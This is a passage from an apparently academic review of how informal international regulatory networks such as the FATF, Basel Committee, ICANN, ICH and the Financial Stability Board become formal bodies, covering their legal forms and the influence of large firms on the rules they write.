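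After 2008 the committee could no longer avoid publicity. Becker and Linder argue that its capital rules had made the crisis worse. In 2009 the committee expanded from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding China, India and Brazil among others. Its charter of January 2013 set out its aims, internal structure and members' responsibilities, and required it to consult the public on new standards. Linder and Rixen therefore count it as an informal body that became contract-based. Although the committee became more formal, the charter states that its decisions have no legal force.

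Changing the IMF was much slower. In December 2010 its governors agreed on a package of reforms that would give emerging economies more votes. The package needed the consent of members with 85% of the votes, so the United States, which held more than 15%, could block it. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, was between these extremes. It changed its structure, decision-making and membership but remained contract-based.

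Part of this result could come from the scale. A body that starts at 0.9 cannot rise by 0.32, however severe the crisis, so treaty bodies would appear to resist change even if they faced no special obstacles. The IMF's voting reform is better evidence of resistance, because it redistributed power without making the IMF noticeably more formal, and it still took five years. The sample of sixteen regulators is also small, especially as the 2008 crisis affected nearly all of them at once.

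### Four ways to become more formal

A charter is only one way for a network to become more formal. Roger (2022), in *Governing Without Law*, a conference paper on finance, distinguishes entanglement, nesting, integration and conversion. In their ordinary sense, the terms would cover cases like these:

- **Entanglement:** A network and a formal organisation come to rely on each other but stay separate. The IMF and the World Bank carry out some country evaluations using the FATF's standards.
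- **Nesting:** A network operates inside a formal organisation, which supplies offices or staff. The FATF's secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris.
- **Integration:** A formal organisation absorbs the network. European securities regulators founded an informal forum in 1997. A committee set up by the European Commission replaced it in 2001, and an EU agency replaced the committee in 2011.
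- **Conversion:** The network gains a legal basis of its own. The Eurasian Group, which applies the FATF's standards in its region, began without a treaty in 2004. Its members signed one in 2011.

These arrangements can overlap, as the FATF's appearance in two of the examples shows. Nesting and entanglement let members use an existing organisation's resources without creating a new one. Integration reduces their independence the most, because the larger organisation's rules and politics apply to their work.

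Roger attributes the choice to three causes. A change in the problem explains when a network formalises, and members' preferences explain which route it takes. The result also depends on whether a nearby formal organisation can lend the network something it lacks, such as trained staff. This third cause usefully extends Linder and Rixen's model, which concentrates on the body's own design. It implies that a network with ample support from a host organisation may never need much staff or legal status of its own.

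### Thirty years of the FATF

The FATF is the best-documented case, mainly because of a doctoral thesis, *Shades of (in)formality* (Rodriguez Toribio, 2022). The thesis traces the FATF's design from 1989 to 2019 using FATF documents and 21 interviews, mostly with national delegates and officials of international organisations.

The G7 and the European Commission wanted faster progress than they expected from the United Nations, so they created the FATF in July 1989 as a temporary task force, and eight other countries joined them. UN officials later worked on a convention against money laundering, but disagreements among member states and rivalry between departments stopped it. The FATF published its 40 recommendations in 1990 and began evaluating its members a year later. It had a presidency that rotated every year, a small steering group and fewer than five staff.

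Rodriguez Toribio divides the organisation into six dimensions and rates the formality of each. A dimension rates higher if it has published procedures, creates legal duties, or involves more staff and outside participants.

| Dimension | 1989–2000 | After 2001 | After 2008 | After 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (what the rules cover, and how members decide this) | Very low: members decided among themselves | Medium: they consulted companies, regional bodies and other organisations | Medium | High: a UN resolution gave one standard legal force |
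| Monitoring | Low to medium: members evaluated each other and published only summaries | Medium: the IMF, World Bank and regional bodies joined in, using a published method | Medium to high: regional bodies gained a more settled role and staff numbers grew | Medium to high |
| Enforcement | Very low: some members chose which countries to list at ad hoc meetings | Very low | Medium: a permanent working group and the plenary took over listing | Medium |
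| Coordination unit (the secretariat) | None or very low | Medium: more staff, with a clear structure and more tasks | Medium | Medium |
| Decision-making | Very low: informal meetings and the steering group settled most matters | Very low, though regional bodies could join plenary discussions | Very low | Low to medium: members rotated more widely and strengthened the presidency |
| Membership | Very low: some members negotiated entry in private | Low: the FATF published general conditions for joining | Low | Low |

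The FATF's largest changes followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, asked an extraordinary plenary of the FATF to take on terrorist financing, and it adopted eight new recommendations at the same meeting. The FATF then had to evaluate many more countries on a subject few of its delegates knew well, so it enlarged its secretariat and split the evaluations with other organisations.

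After the 2008 crisis, the G20 asked the FATF to help protect the financial system. The FATF relaunched its lists of countries with weak controls, and in 2012 it extended its rules to tax crimes and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It also began to grade countries on how well their systems worked in practice, in addition to what their laws required.

The rise of Islamic State from 2014 led to fewer changes, partly because the FATF already had rules on terrorist financing. In 2016 members reviewed the FATF's design and considered giving it legal status in France and its own headquarters, but rejected both. One head of delegation explained that members did not want higher costs, or a body in which diplomats outnumbered technical experts. In April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended, so members no longer had to renew it every few years, but the FATF did not become a treaty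 organisation.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The thesis rates membership as very low in one place and low in another for the same period. The high rating for scope rests on a Security Council resolution of March 2019, which required states to make terrorist financing a serious crime. But the Council had already required states in 2001 to criminalise it, and in the new resolution it only "strongly urges" them to apply the FATF's standards as a whole. The overall pattern would hold even if scope were rated lower, because monitoring also became much more formal than membership and decision-making did.

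### What powerful members kept informal

Rodriguez Toribio argues that powerful members prefer informality because it gives them control with little scrutiny. They accept more formal procedures mainly where they have least to lose. A published method for evaluating countries binds everyone, including the United States, but it doesn't let anyone outvote the United States. It also makes the FATF's judgements on non-members easier to defend.

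If the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published exact conditions for joining, any country that met them could demand a seat and a share in all later decisions. Founding members would then have to admit countries they didn't want or openly discriminate against them. Instead, they admitted countries selectively to gain wider regional reach and more legitimacy. Russia and South Africa joined in 2003, and China joined in 2007.

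The same countries kept control of decisions through the steering group. Its seats were supposed to rotate, but according to the thesis the most powerful members kept theirs throughout the thirty years. Most decisions were settled before the plenary met. In return, weaker countries could help draft standards and had more influence over their own evaluations.

Staffing followed the same division. Independent staff mostly worked on standards and evaluations. Listing decisions could harm an ally or help a rival, and the few secretariat staff who worked on them were usually officials on loan from governments. When David Lewis resigned as the FATF's executive secretary in late 2021, he urged members in his letter to protect the secretariat and its "professional status".

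A theory like this can be hard to disprove because it can explain informality as powerful members getting what they wanted and formalisation as a compromise they made. But Rodriguez Toribio made some specific predictions, and two failed. One was that enforcement would become about as formal as scope and monitoring, but powerful members kept more ways around the written enforcement procedures. The other was that the secretariat would become more formal whenever the FATF needed new expertise, but after 2014 it did not. The thesis revised the theory to fit these results, so a fair test of the new version would need a different organisation.

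### Agreements without a final goal

Some organisations gain authority even without a crisis. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the founding agreement. A closed-ended agreement sets a specific goal, such as free trade between its members. An open-ended agreement sets a vaguer one, such as an "ever closer union", and leaves members to work out what it requires.

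The North American Free Trade Agreement had a closed-ended purpose, and its institutions changed very little in about thirty years. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc founded in 1991, had an open-ended purpose and added bodies including a secretariat, a parliament and a permanent tribunal for reviewing disputes.

In Lenz and colleagues' account, an open-ended agreement lets members take up new subjects without renegotiating their basic purpose. As the subjects multiply, governments find it harder to manage everything themselves and need someone to set the agenda, collect information they all trust and settle disputes about the rules. They may also give parliaments or other groups a role, so that people at home accept the results.

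Lenz and colleagues tested this with data on 41 regional organisations from 1950 to 2019. They counted how many of 25 policy areas each organisation worked in and scored its delegation from 0 to 1. Delegation here means the authority an organisation has given to bodies that governments do not directly control.

| Founding agreement | Average increase in policy areas | Average increase in delegation score |
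|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 8.1 | 0.21 |
| Closed-ended | 3.1 | 0.07 |

With other influences controlled for, an open-ended agreement was associated with about 0.14 extra policy areas a year, or one every seven years. Governments seldom took back authority they had delegated. The score fell in only 22 of 1,888 year-to-year comparisons. Similarly, the FATF's members never reversed an increase in formality in any of the six dimensions.

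Public opposition can stop this growth. In a mostly democratic organisation that attracted no protests, adding about six policy areas was associated with a rise of 0.07 in the delegation score. With about 30 reported protest events a year, the association was no longer distinguishable from zero. Politicians who face elections become less willing to hand over authority when voters are angry about it.

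The founders may have written a vague agreement because they already wanted the organisation to grow, in which case their ambition, rather than the wording, could explain its growth. To address this, Lenz and colleagues used only the variation in agreements that they could predict from whether the founding members had once shared a colonial ruler or a state, and the result held. This correction is only partly convincing, because a shared past can also leave countries with a common language and similar laws, which might make cooperation easier whatever the agreement said.

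It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to networks. Every organisation in the sample had a written constitution and at least 30 permanent staff, which the FATF lacked for its first decade. The FATF's 2019 mandate is also open-ended in a different sense, since it has no expiry date but still has a fairly specific purpose. The FATF moved from drug money to terrorism and tax crimes because its members could change its remit at a meeting, without ratifying anything. For an informal body, then, the wording of the founding agreement probably matters less than whether the members still agree on what to do next.

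### Which explanation fits best

Researchers can exaggerate the importance of crises in formalisation by dividing a network's history at them. Rodriguez Toribio splits the FATF's history at 2001, 2008 and 2014, so every change after 2001 falls in a period that begins with a shock. Some of these changes had little to do with the shock before them. Rodriguez Toribio notes that the FATF's work on financing weapons of mass destruction was unrelated to the financial crisis, and the open-ended mandate came in 2019, five years after the last of these dates. The FATF had also introduced evaluations and a secretariat in the early 1990s without any comparable shock.

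A crisis can make reform possible without determining what the members will change. Moschella and Tsingou sum up financial regulation after 2008 as "big expectations but small change" in *The financial crisis and the politics of reform*. The crisis made reform of the Basel Committee possible, but its members could have admitted more countries without writing a charter.

Loss of legitimacy explains more about how networks formalise. *The European Union in the Transnational Financial Regulatory Arena* (2019) describes how trust in independent technical experts turned to distrust after the financial crisis. Widening membership and consulting the public were plausible responses. The FATF had published few criteria for its first blacklist. In response to criticism of that list, it gave the later version a clearer procedure and included regional representatives.

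But criticism does not explain which parts members left alone. Critics have often called the FATF a club for rich countries, yet its membership and decision-making changed least. Members who formalised mainly to satisfy these critics would have started there. The Basel Committee also fits this explanation poorly, because it gained members and tasks after its rules had failed. *Continuity Despite Weakness* (2023) treats the committee's survival as something that needs explaining. One likely reason is that governments wanted new capital rules quickly and had no other body ready to write them.

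The need for expertise fits the FATF's expansion after 2001 well, but the FATF later drew most of its expertise from the IMF, the World Bank and regional bodies. This supports Roger's point about nearby organisations more than the simple idea that harder work produces a larger secretariat.

Learning is hard to separate from loss of legitimacy, because much of what the FATF's members learned was that other countries resented unclear procedures. There is clearer evidence that organisations learn from each other. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* finds that when the EU delegated more authority, other regional organisations tended to do so too, but only if their founding agreements were open-ended. It also finds that delegation grew faster in organisations that had closer contact with the EU. Their members may have copied the EU because delegation seemed to work there, or because the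 EU encouraged them.

The interests of strong members best explain which parts of a network formalise. These interests also influenced the design of the Financial Stability Forum, which later became the Financial Stability Board and, in 2013, a Swiss association. *Transatlantic Competition Over Institutional Design* (2015), published by AICGS, a Washington institute that studies Germany, describes research on the forum's founding. Germany proposed a body of global regulators and international financial institutions without national representatives. The United States feared that such a body could impose standards on it, and used its financial weight to secure a place for finance ministries. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) describe a similar motive beyond finance, writing that powerful Western states had grown tired of being outvoted by developing countries in international organisations.

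Strong members' interests explain timing much less well. The United States was the FATF's most influential member both before and after the September 2001 attacks, but it wanted the FATF to work on terrorist financing only after them.

The explanations partly answer different questions. Crises and criticism influence when members reconsider a network's design, strong members largely decide which parts become more formal, and nearby organisations affect how much the network has to build for itself. Together, these explanations fit both the FATF and the Basel Committee, but they could easily be made to fit almost any history. The combination would be more convincing if it also predicted a failure, for example that a network with no host organisation would break down unless its members paid for a secretariat.

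### Networks that disappeared

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes largely from finance and from bodies that survived. Rodriguez Toribio chose the FATF as a "positive case", meaning one where the change the theory was meant to explain had already happened. Such a case can show how a network formalises, but not how often this happens.

Studying only the networks that survived can also overstate how often crises lead networks to formalise. Suppose a crisis hits 100 networks. Twenty formalise, and all of them survive. Of the 80 that don't, half close and leave few records. A researcher who studies the 60 survivors will find that a third of them formalised, when the true share was a fifth. The researcher may also conclude that crises usually lead to reform or no change, when closure was as common as no change and twice as common as formalising.

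CoCom, an informal export-control body, closed without becoming a formal organisation. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to keep military technology from communist countries. It had a small secretariat in Paris but no treaty. After the Cold War ended, its members closed it in March 1994, and in 1996 many of them helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no treaty either. The end of the Cold War was a severe shock to this loosely organised body, but a study of only those regulators that survived until 2017 would have missed the case because CoCom had already closed.

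Networks in finance also have unusual advantages. Bank supervisors can apply a new standard under powers they already have, and the Bank for International Settlements, the OECD and the IMF could supply offices or staff. Frequent crises keep ministers interested. *Using the Financial Action Taskforce as a Model?* (2015) examines whether the FATF's success could be repeated against other kinds of international crime, where governments may lack a single industry as easy to supervise as banking.

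A better study would follow every network founded in a given period, in several fields, whether it grew, stayed the same or closed. Vabulas and Snidal's dataset is a start because it includes defunct organisations, but it does not record the finer changes in monitoring or decision-making that Rodriguez Toribio found in the FATF. Many of the people who could describe such changes in a network that closed decades ago may no longer be alive.

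## The legal forms a network can take when it becomes permanent

A network that lasts needs somebody to employ its staff, rent its office and own its documents, and a group without legal personality can't do any of this in its own name. A member or host organisation often does it on the group's behalf. Members who want a more secure arrangement can set up a company or an association, seek a mandate from a legislature or the United Nations, or merge the network into an existing organisation.

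Most of these forms make it easier to pay for staff, but they differ widely in legal authority. A body can have a bank account, a lease and forty employees but no legal power to give orders. Founders usually agree to give it a bank account much sooner than they agree to give it that power.

### A private corporation for internet names

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. It depends on a single master list of endings such as .org and .de, called the root zone file. If two rival lists were in wide use, the same name could lead to different websites.

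For about 25 years the computer scientist Jon Postel kept track of the internet's names and numbers. He began as a graduate student in Los Angeles and continued at the University of Southern California, under contracts with the US Defense Department's research agency. People came to call this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), although no law gave Postel any authority.

Commercial use made the arrangement hard to sustain. *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists the complaints: one company registered .com names without competition, trademark owners were fighting over domain names, and users abroad wanted a say. Names had also become too valuable for people with no formal accountability to decide when to add new endings.

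Replacing Postel's arrangement with a corporation took about two and a half years:

1. In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 new registries, each selling names under as many as three new endings. Many engineers objected.
2. In September, IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards, set up an international committee. It proposed seven new endings and arbitration for trademark disputes, but critics complained that engineers dominated it and that businesses had too little say.
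3. In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the system.
4. In June 1998 NTIA called on the private sector to form a non-profit corporation.
5. In October IANA proposed the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), incorporated in California. Its submission included bylaws and nominees for an interim board, according to ICANN's *Internet Address Arbiter Proposed Transfer of Function to Private Sector* (1998). Postel died on 16 October.
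6. In November the Commerce Department signed a memorandum of understanding with ICANN.

ICANN gets most of its power from contracts, and no statute gives it authority. A company that wants to run a domain ending such as .shop, or to sell names under it, must sign a contract with ICANN, pay fees and follow its policies. The fees now support more than 400 staff. In 1999 ICANN used these contracts to make buyers of .com names accept arbitration if a trademark owner accused them of registering a name in bad faith. National endings such as .de are largely outside this system.

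The US government kept some oversight through a series of agreements, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* describes. The 1998 memorandum lasted until 2006, and a second agreement lasted until 2009. The next agreement was voluntary, and either side could leave at any time. A separate contract let NTIA check each change to the root zone file before it took effect. NTIA never refused a change, and its *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) described the agency's role as "largely clerical". Other governments still resented this role, and some wanted the UN's telecommunications agency to take over.

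In March 2014 NTIA offered to give up the contract if internet users, companies and engineers could agree on a plan, but it ruled out putting governments in charge. The group working on domain names had 19 members and 115 other participants. They disagreed about whether a new organisation or ICANN itself should oversee the work. They compromised by having ICANN supervise a new affiliate, which would do the technical work under contract.

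Critics in Congress feared that hostile governments would gain influence, and for a time Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the handover. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge turned them down the day before the contract expired. *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community* (Jett, 2016) announced the expiry on 1 October 2016. NTIA's role, which it had always called temporary, had lasted 18 years.

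The 2016 plan gave ICANN's community powers to challenge board decisions and enforce its rights in court. Governments got much less power than a treaty would have given them. They can advise the board, but their officials can't be voting members. The board needs 60% of its votes to reject advice that no government objects to.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites the internet as evidence that self-organising governance can last. The paper says a US agency appointed ICANN's original board, which is hard to reconcile with IANA's list of nominees, although the government did review IANA's proposal. ICANN has lasted, but it controls a list that everyone who uses the internet needs, and few other networks control anything similar that they could base contracts on.

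### An informal body with a company to pay its bills

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has become permanent without incorporating. It began in January 1986 as a meeting of 21 researchers. It works by rough consensus and still has no formal membership.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) gradually came to rely on other organisations for tasks that require a legal person. The Internet Society, founded in 1992, gave the IETF a legal home and much of its funding. In 2005 a trust took over the IETF's copyrights and other intellectual property. By the late 2010s it had become unclear which decisions belonged to the society and which to the engineers, so in August 2018 the society created a company, IETF Administration LLC. The company employs staff, signs contracts with hotels and collects meeting fees and sponsorship, but it has no authority over the standards.

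A company owned by the Internet Society takes responsibility for obligations such as leases, while the IETF's engineers keep their own procedures. The engineers still depend financially on the Internet Society, which gets much of its own income from .org names. This arrangement suits the IETF better than it would suit a regulator, because the IETF doesn't need legal authority for people to use its work. An engineer can adopt a protocol without anyone's permission.

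The transfer of US oversight hardly disturbed the IETF, which proposed to keep its existing agreements with ICANN. The IETF was responsible for the part of the plan that covered technical parameters, such as the numbers that identify different protocols. It finished that part in January 2015, while the group working on names missed the same deadline.

### Two Swiss associations

Swiss law makes it unusually easy to give a network legal personality. Under Article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a non-commercial association becomes a legal person once its written articles show that its founders intend it to be one. The articles must set out its purpose, resources and organisation, but no parliament has to ratify them.

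The drug industry and its regulators took 25 years to use this option. In April 1990 regulators and manufacturers' associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), a hybrid network. At the time, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in all three markets often had to repeat tests to satisfy each regulator. ICH wrote common guidelines on how to test drugs, manufacture them and run clinical trials, and regulators applied these under their own laws.

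Manufacturers had a large role in writing their own rules, but ICH reduced it in stages. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* records that in 2010–12 industry members lost the right to chair the groups developing standards. In 2012 regulators gained the final say on guidelines, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). On 23 October 2015 the conference became a Swiss association and changed "Conference" in its name to "Council".

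*ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016) gives two practical reasons for the legal change. The informal setting would have been hard to maintain with more participants, and members wanted to depend less on industry money. An association could charge all its members a fee and own property. In 2017 ICH took over MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms for reporting side effects, from the manufacturers' international federation. More than 6,000 organisations used the dictionary.

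Regulators that want to join ICH must have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts. They must also have implemented three basic guidelines covering how long drugs keep, how companies make active ingredients, and how researchers conduct clinical trials. ICH grew from 8 members and 2 observers in 2015 to 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

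A larger membership could easily have slowed ICH down, but its assembly can vote if it fails to reach consensus. Only regulators can vote on adopting a guideline. Manufacturers can still influence it before that vote, because they help draft the text and ICH seeks their agreement on it before regulators consult the public.

The Financial Stability Board, which succeeded the informal Financial Stability Forum in 2009, became a Swiss association more quickly, and its members were more explicit about not wanting a treaty. In November 2011 G20 leaders asked for a more permanent organisation. Seven months later, *Strengthening FSB Capacity, Resources and Governance* (Financial Stability Board, 2012) rejected a treaty "at this juncture" and recommended an association. The Financial Stability Board (2013) announced its new status on 28 January 2013, less than 15 months after the leaders' request.

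The Bank for International Settlements provided the board's premises and funding under a multi-year agreement. The board also had legal immunities because it operated under the bank's existing agreement with Switzerland. Members therefore did not have to pay a membership fee or negotiate separately with the Swiss government, but the board depended on another organisation for its budget.

The founders of the Financial Stability Board kept its articles of association separate from its charter. The articles cover the legal entity, including its accounts, liability and officers, while the charter covers financial policy. Under the articles as amended by the Financial Stability Board (2025), policy decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". Decisions require consensus, and a member can withdraw at any time or stay out of work that conflicts with its own laws.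 Becoming a legal entity allowed the board to sign contracts without obliging its members to follow its financial policy.

### A statutory board for data protection

Only a legislature could give the European Union's data protection authorities the power to overrule one another. A 1995 directive set up an advisory group of these authorities, called the Article 29 Working Party after the article that created it. The group published opinions on how to interpret the law, but an authority that disagreed could ignore them.

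This became a serious problem as large technology companies based their European operations in one country, often Ireland, and served users in all the others. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation. Legislators adopted it in 2016, and on 25 May 2018 the European Data Protection Board replaced the working party.

The people and their work hardly changed. The board consists of the heads of the national authorities, or their representatives, and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The supervisor also provides the secretariat, and the Commission attends without a vote, according to *General information* from UODO, Poland's data protection authority. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *European Data Protection Board* says that on its first day the board endorsed the working party's guidance on the new law. The main difference was that the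 board could now settle disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. Such a decision needs a two-thirds majority at first, but a simple majority is enough if members are still divided after two months.

The WhatsApp case shows how this works:

1. In December 2018 the Irish authority began to investigate whether the messaging service told people clearly enough what it did with their data.
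2. In December 2020 it sent a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Several objected, and they could not agree.
3. In July 2021 the board found further infringements and required Ireland to reconsider the fine.
4. Ireland's final decision, that September, imposed fines of €225 million.
5. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision, but in December 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear the case. It ruled that WhatsApp could challenge only the Irish decision, in an Irish court.
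6. In February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and sent the case back to the General Court.

In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the board's decision left Ireland no discretion over the points it settled, so it directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The working party's opinions did not bind anyone in this way. The board's members gained the power to overrule a national regulator, but court challenges to their decisions can now last years. More than seven years after the investigation began, the General Court had yet to rule on whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

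National authorities also lost some control. When the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's regulator to investigate Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp further, the regulator challenged the order in court and lost in January 2025. A voluntary network could hardly have forced it to investigate.

### A permanent place at the United Nations

The Internet Governance Forum came out of the dispute over American influence on ICANN. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, some governments wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee internet names and numbers, but the United States refused. The compromise was an annual forum where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could discuss internet policy without negotiating anything.

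The forum first met in Athens in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed the mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made the forum permanent in December 2025. Its organisers no longer have to persuade governments to renew it. However, its small secretariat has depended mainly on voluntary contributions, and a permanent mandate doesn't oblige any donor to give more.

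As soon as the forum became permanent, the argument about what it is for reopened. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), published by DENIC, which runs the .de domain, describes an expert meeting in New York that April. The meeting produced 68 recommendations, including planning several years ahead and producing more useful policy papers. Four new networks will work on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and infrastructure.

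The experts advised against a separate track for governments and suggested adapting existing ministerial sessions instead. They worried that a separate track could eventually turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate, which several governments had been asking for since 2005. The forum's lack of power is probably one reason it survived for twenty years, since neither side had much to lose by renewing it.

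By contrast, UN work on cyber security started with governments as the only full participants. Between 2004 and 2021 the General Assembly set up six temporary groups of government experts, from 15 to 25 countries each. Four of the groups each agreed on a report. The 2015 report contained 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

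In 2018, rivalry between the United States and Russia led the Assembly to create both another expert group, which the United States supported, and a working group open to all states, which Russia preferred. A second open working group followed in 2021. At its last session, in July 2025, states agreed to replace these temporary groups with a permanent Global Mechanism, whose first meeting was due in New York in July 2026.

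Every UN member can take part in the permanent mechanism, and states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years. But it decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and the norms remain voluntary. Russia has long wanted a treaty on the subject, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law. The mechanism gives them a regular place to debate the question, which is better than having two rival groups, but it does little to make a binding rule more likely.

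### Absorption by the OECD

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with 15 members. It brought together governments, researchers and other experts, and the experts worked on practical projects in areas such as responsible AI and the future of work. The OECD hosted its secretariat from the start, and research centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. In Roger's terms, the partnership was nested in the OECD, and it kept its own membership and council.

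By 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence had overlapping members and were doing similar work. In July of that year, at a meeting in New Delhi, they combined their work on AI under the partnership's name. The combined partnership began with 44 members, including every OECD country and some countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. It had 47 members by 2026. All members participate on an equal footing.

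The merger gave the partnership a closer connection to the OECD's staff, its data on national AI policies and its widely used AI principles. It also avoided the cost of building another organisation. But the partnership now depends more on the OECD, whose governing council gives no vote to some countries, such as India and Brazil, that have equal standing in the partnership.

DENIC reports that many developing countries, particularly in Africa, see the partnership as a Western instrument that pays too little attention to their interests. The OECD rejects this and points out that its tools are open to everyone. The complaint is partly about membership and would probably exist without the merger, but closer ties to an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies make it harder to answer.

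### How the forms compare

Setting up a legal entity is fairly quick if the entity has no authority over governments. The Financial Stability Board took less than 15 months, and ICANN took about 17 from Clinton's directive to its agreement with the Commerce Department. The European Data Protection Board took more than six years from the Commission's proposal, but most of that time went on other parts of a long and disputed law, so the comparison exaggerates the delay. Still, a legislature that gives a body power over others also has to decide how the body votes, who can appeal and what happens to national authorities that disagree.

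The way a body makes decisions tends to match its powers. The Financial Stability Board and the UN cyber mechanism require consensus, which protects every member but can make decisions slow or vague. The European Data Protection Board can outvote a national authority, because a power to settle disputes would be useless if the losing side could veto the result. ICH is in between: its members can vote when consensus fails, but regulators have no legal duty to apply the outcome.

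Legal form alone is a poor guide to a body's influence. ICANN, a private corporation, has more practical power over its field than the Internet Governance Forum has under a UN mandate, because companies need contracts with ICANN to do business.

| Form and case | Trigger | Powers gained | Powers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation: ICANN, 1998 | Commercial use of the internet and pressure to end US control | Employ staff, charge fees and bind companies by contract | Authority over governments, and until 2016 the final check on root zone changes |
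| Separate support company: IETF, 2018 | Unclear division of work with the Internet Society | Employ staff, raise money and sign contracts | Any say over the standards |
| Swiss association: ICH, 2015 | More participants and dependence on industry money | Charge fees, own property and admit members under published rules | Power to make guidelines binding, and industry's vote on adopting them |
| Swiss association: Financial Stability Board, 2013 | G20 request after the financial crisis | Sign contracts and have a more secure budget | Binding policy decisions and majority voting |
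| Body created by statute: European Data Protection Board, 2018 | National authorities applying one law differently | Bind national authorities by majority vote | Direct power to fine companies, and freedom from court review |
| UN mandate: Internet Governance Forum, permanent from 2025 | End of its third temporary mandate | Continue without renewal | Negotiation and binding decisions |
| UN mandate: cyber mechanism, agreed in 2025 | End of the last temporary working group | Meet regularly with all UN members | Majority decisions on policy and enforcement of norms |
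| Absorption: Global Partnership on AI, 2024 | Overlap with the OECD's own work | Closer access to OECD staff, data and members | Full independence from the OECD, and binding rules |

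## Who takes part and who can be held to account

Drug manufacturers can no longer vote on ICH's guidelines, but they still help draft them, and drafting may give them more influence than voting did. The first draft of a rule settles which problem the rule addresses and which options are open. People who join later have to argue for changes to a text that its drafters may have spent years on.

*Timing as a source of regulatory influence* (Lall 2015) describes how large firms influence the rules of global finance. Few people outside the largest banks and accounting firms understand the subject as well as the regulators do, so regulators ask those firms for advice and borrow their staff. The firms therefore hear about new rules early and can propose parts of them. Once a committee has turned a proposal into a long technical draft, it is hard to abandon. Regulators in a network also don't face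 voters, so they have less reason to reopen a draft because it hurts somebody in their own country.

Lall tested this on seven disputed rules from the Basel Committee and the International Accounting Standards Board. Lall used official documents, press releases and interviews to trace who became involved and when, what they wanted, and what each final rule contained. This method can distinguish between theories that predict the same winner. If large banks won by threatening to move abroad, for example, there should be some record of the threats.

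### Large banks and Basel II

Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, banks calculated their capital requirements using fixed weights for different kinds of borrower. Its successor, Basel II, let large banks estimate credit risk with their own models. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for the world's largest banks, was involved from the start:

1. In November 1997 the institute pressed the Basel Committee to give more recognition to banks' own risk models.
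2. In September 1998 the committee decided to replace Basel I.
3. Its first draft, in 1999, discussed the use of such models in a few paragraphs.
4. In mid-2000 a committee working group began informal work with the institute on the details.
5. The second draft, in 2001, ran to 139 pages and set out the method in full. Small American banks and the South African banking association objected that it favoured large banks.
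6. In 2002 five large developing countries protested at a committee meeting. The chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".
7. The committee published the final agreement in 2004, with few changes to this part.

The committee's own impact study found that a large bank using the most advanced method could be required to hold up to 26.7% less capital than under Basel I, while a small bank using the standard method would have to hold 1.7% more.

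Lall found little evidence for two rival explanations. Basel II divided American banks from one another, so it was not simply a victory for the country with the largest market. Banks could not have credibly threatened to move abroad, because more than 100 countries already applied Basel I and almost all planned to adopt Basel II.

Early involvement is harder to separate from wealth and expertise, since the banks that arrived first were also the largest. A dispute over accounting rules helps distinguish their effects. In 2002 the accounting board published a draft that let companies value any financial asset at its current market price, an option that large accounting firms favoured. Continental European banks were also rich and expert, and President Jacques Chirac of France took up their case, but they had joined the discussion late and won only minor changes.

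Regulators may also have had their own reasons for wanting models. Basel I gave nearly all company loans the same weight, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital. The study can't show how often early movers fail, because they got most of what they wanted on all seven rules.

Lall argues that large banks' use of their own risk models let them understate their risks before the 2008 crisis. This argument fits Europe better than the United States, where regulators adopted their version of Basel II only in December 2007. The large banks' advantage could also be reversed, though slowly. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

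The evidence on Basel III is weaker. Lall treats the new minimum for the highest-quality capital, 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, as a success for large banks. But the agreement added a buffer of 2.5 percentage points, and banks that dip into it face limits on dividends and bonuses. Wilf also found that bank shares fell on news of the agreement, which would be unlikely if the banks had simply got their way.

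### Who writes Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act, doesn't publish a list of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 people who said in their online profiles that they took part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
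| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

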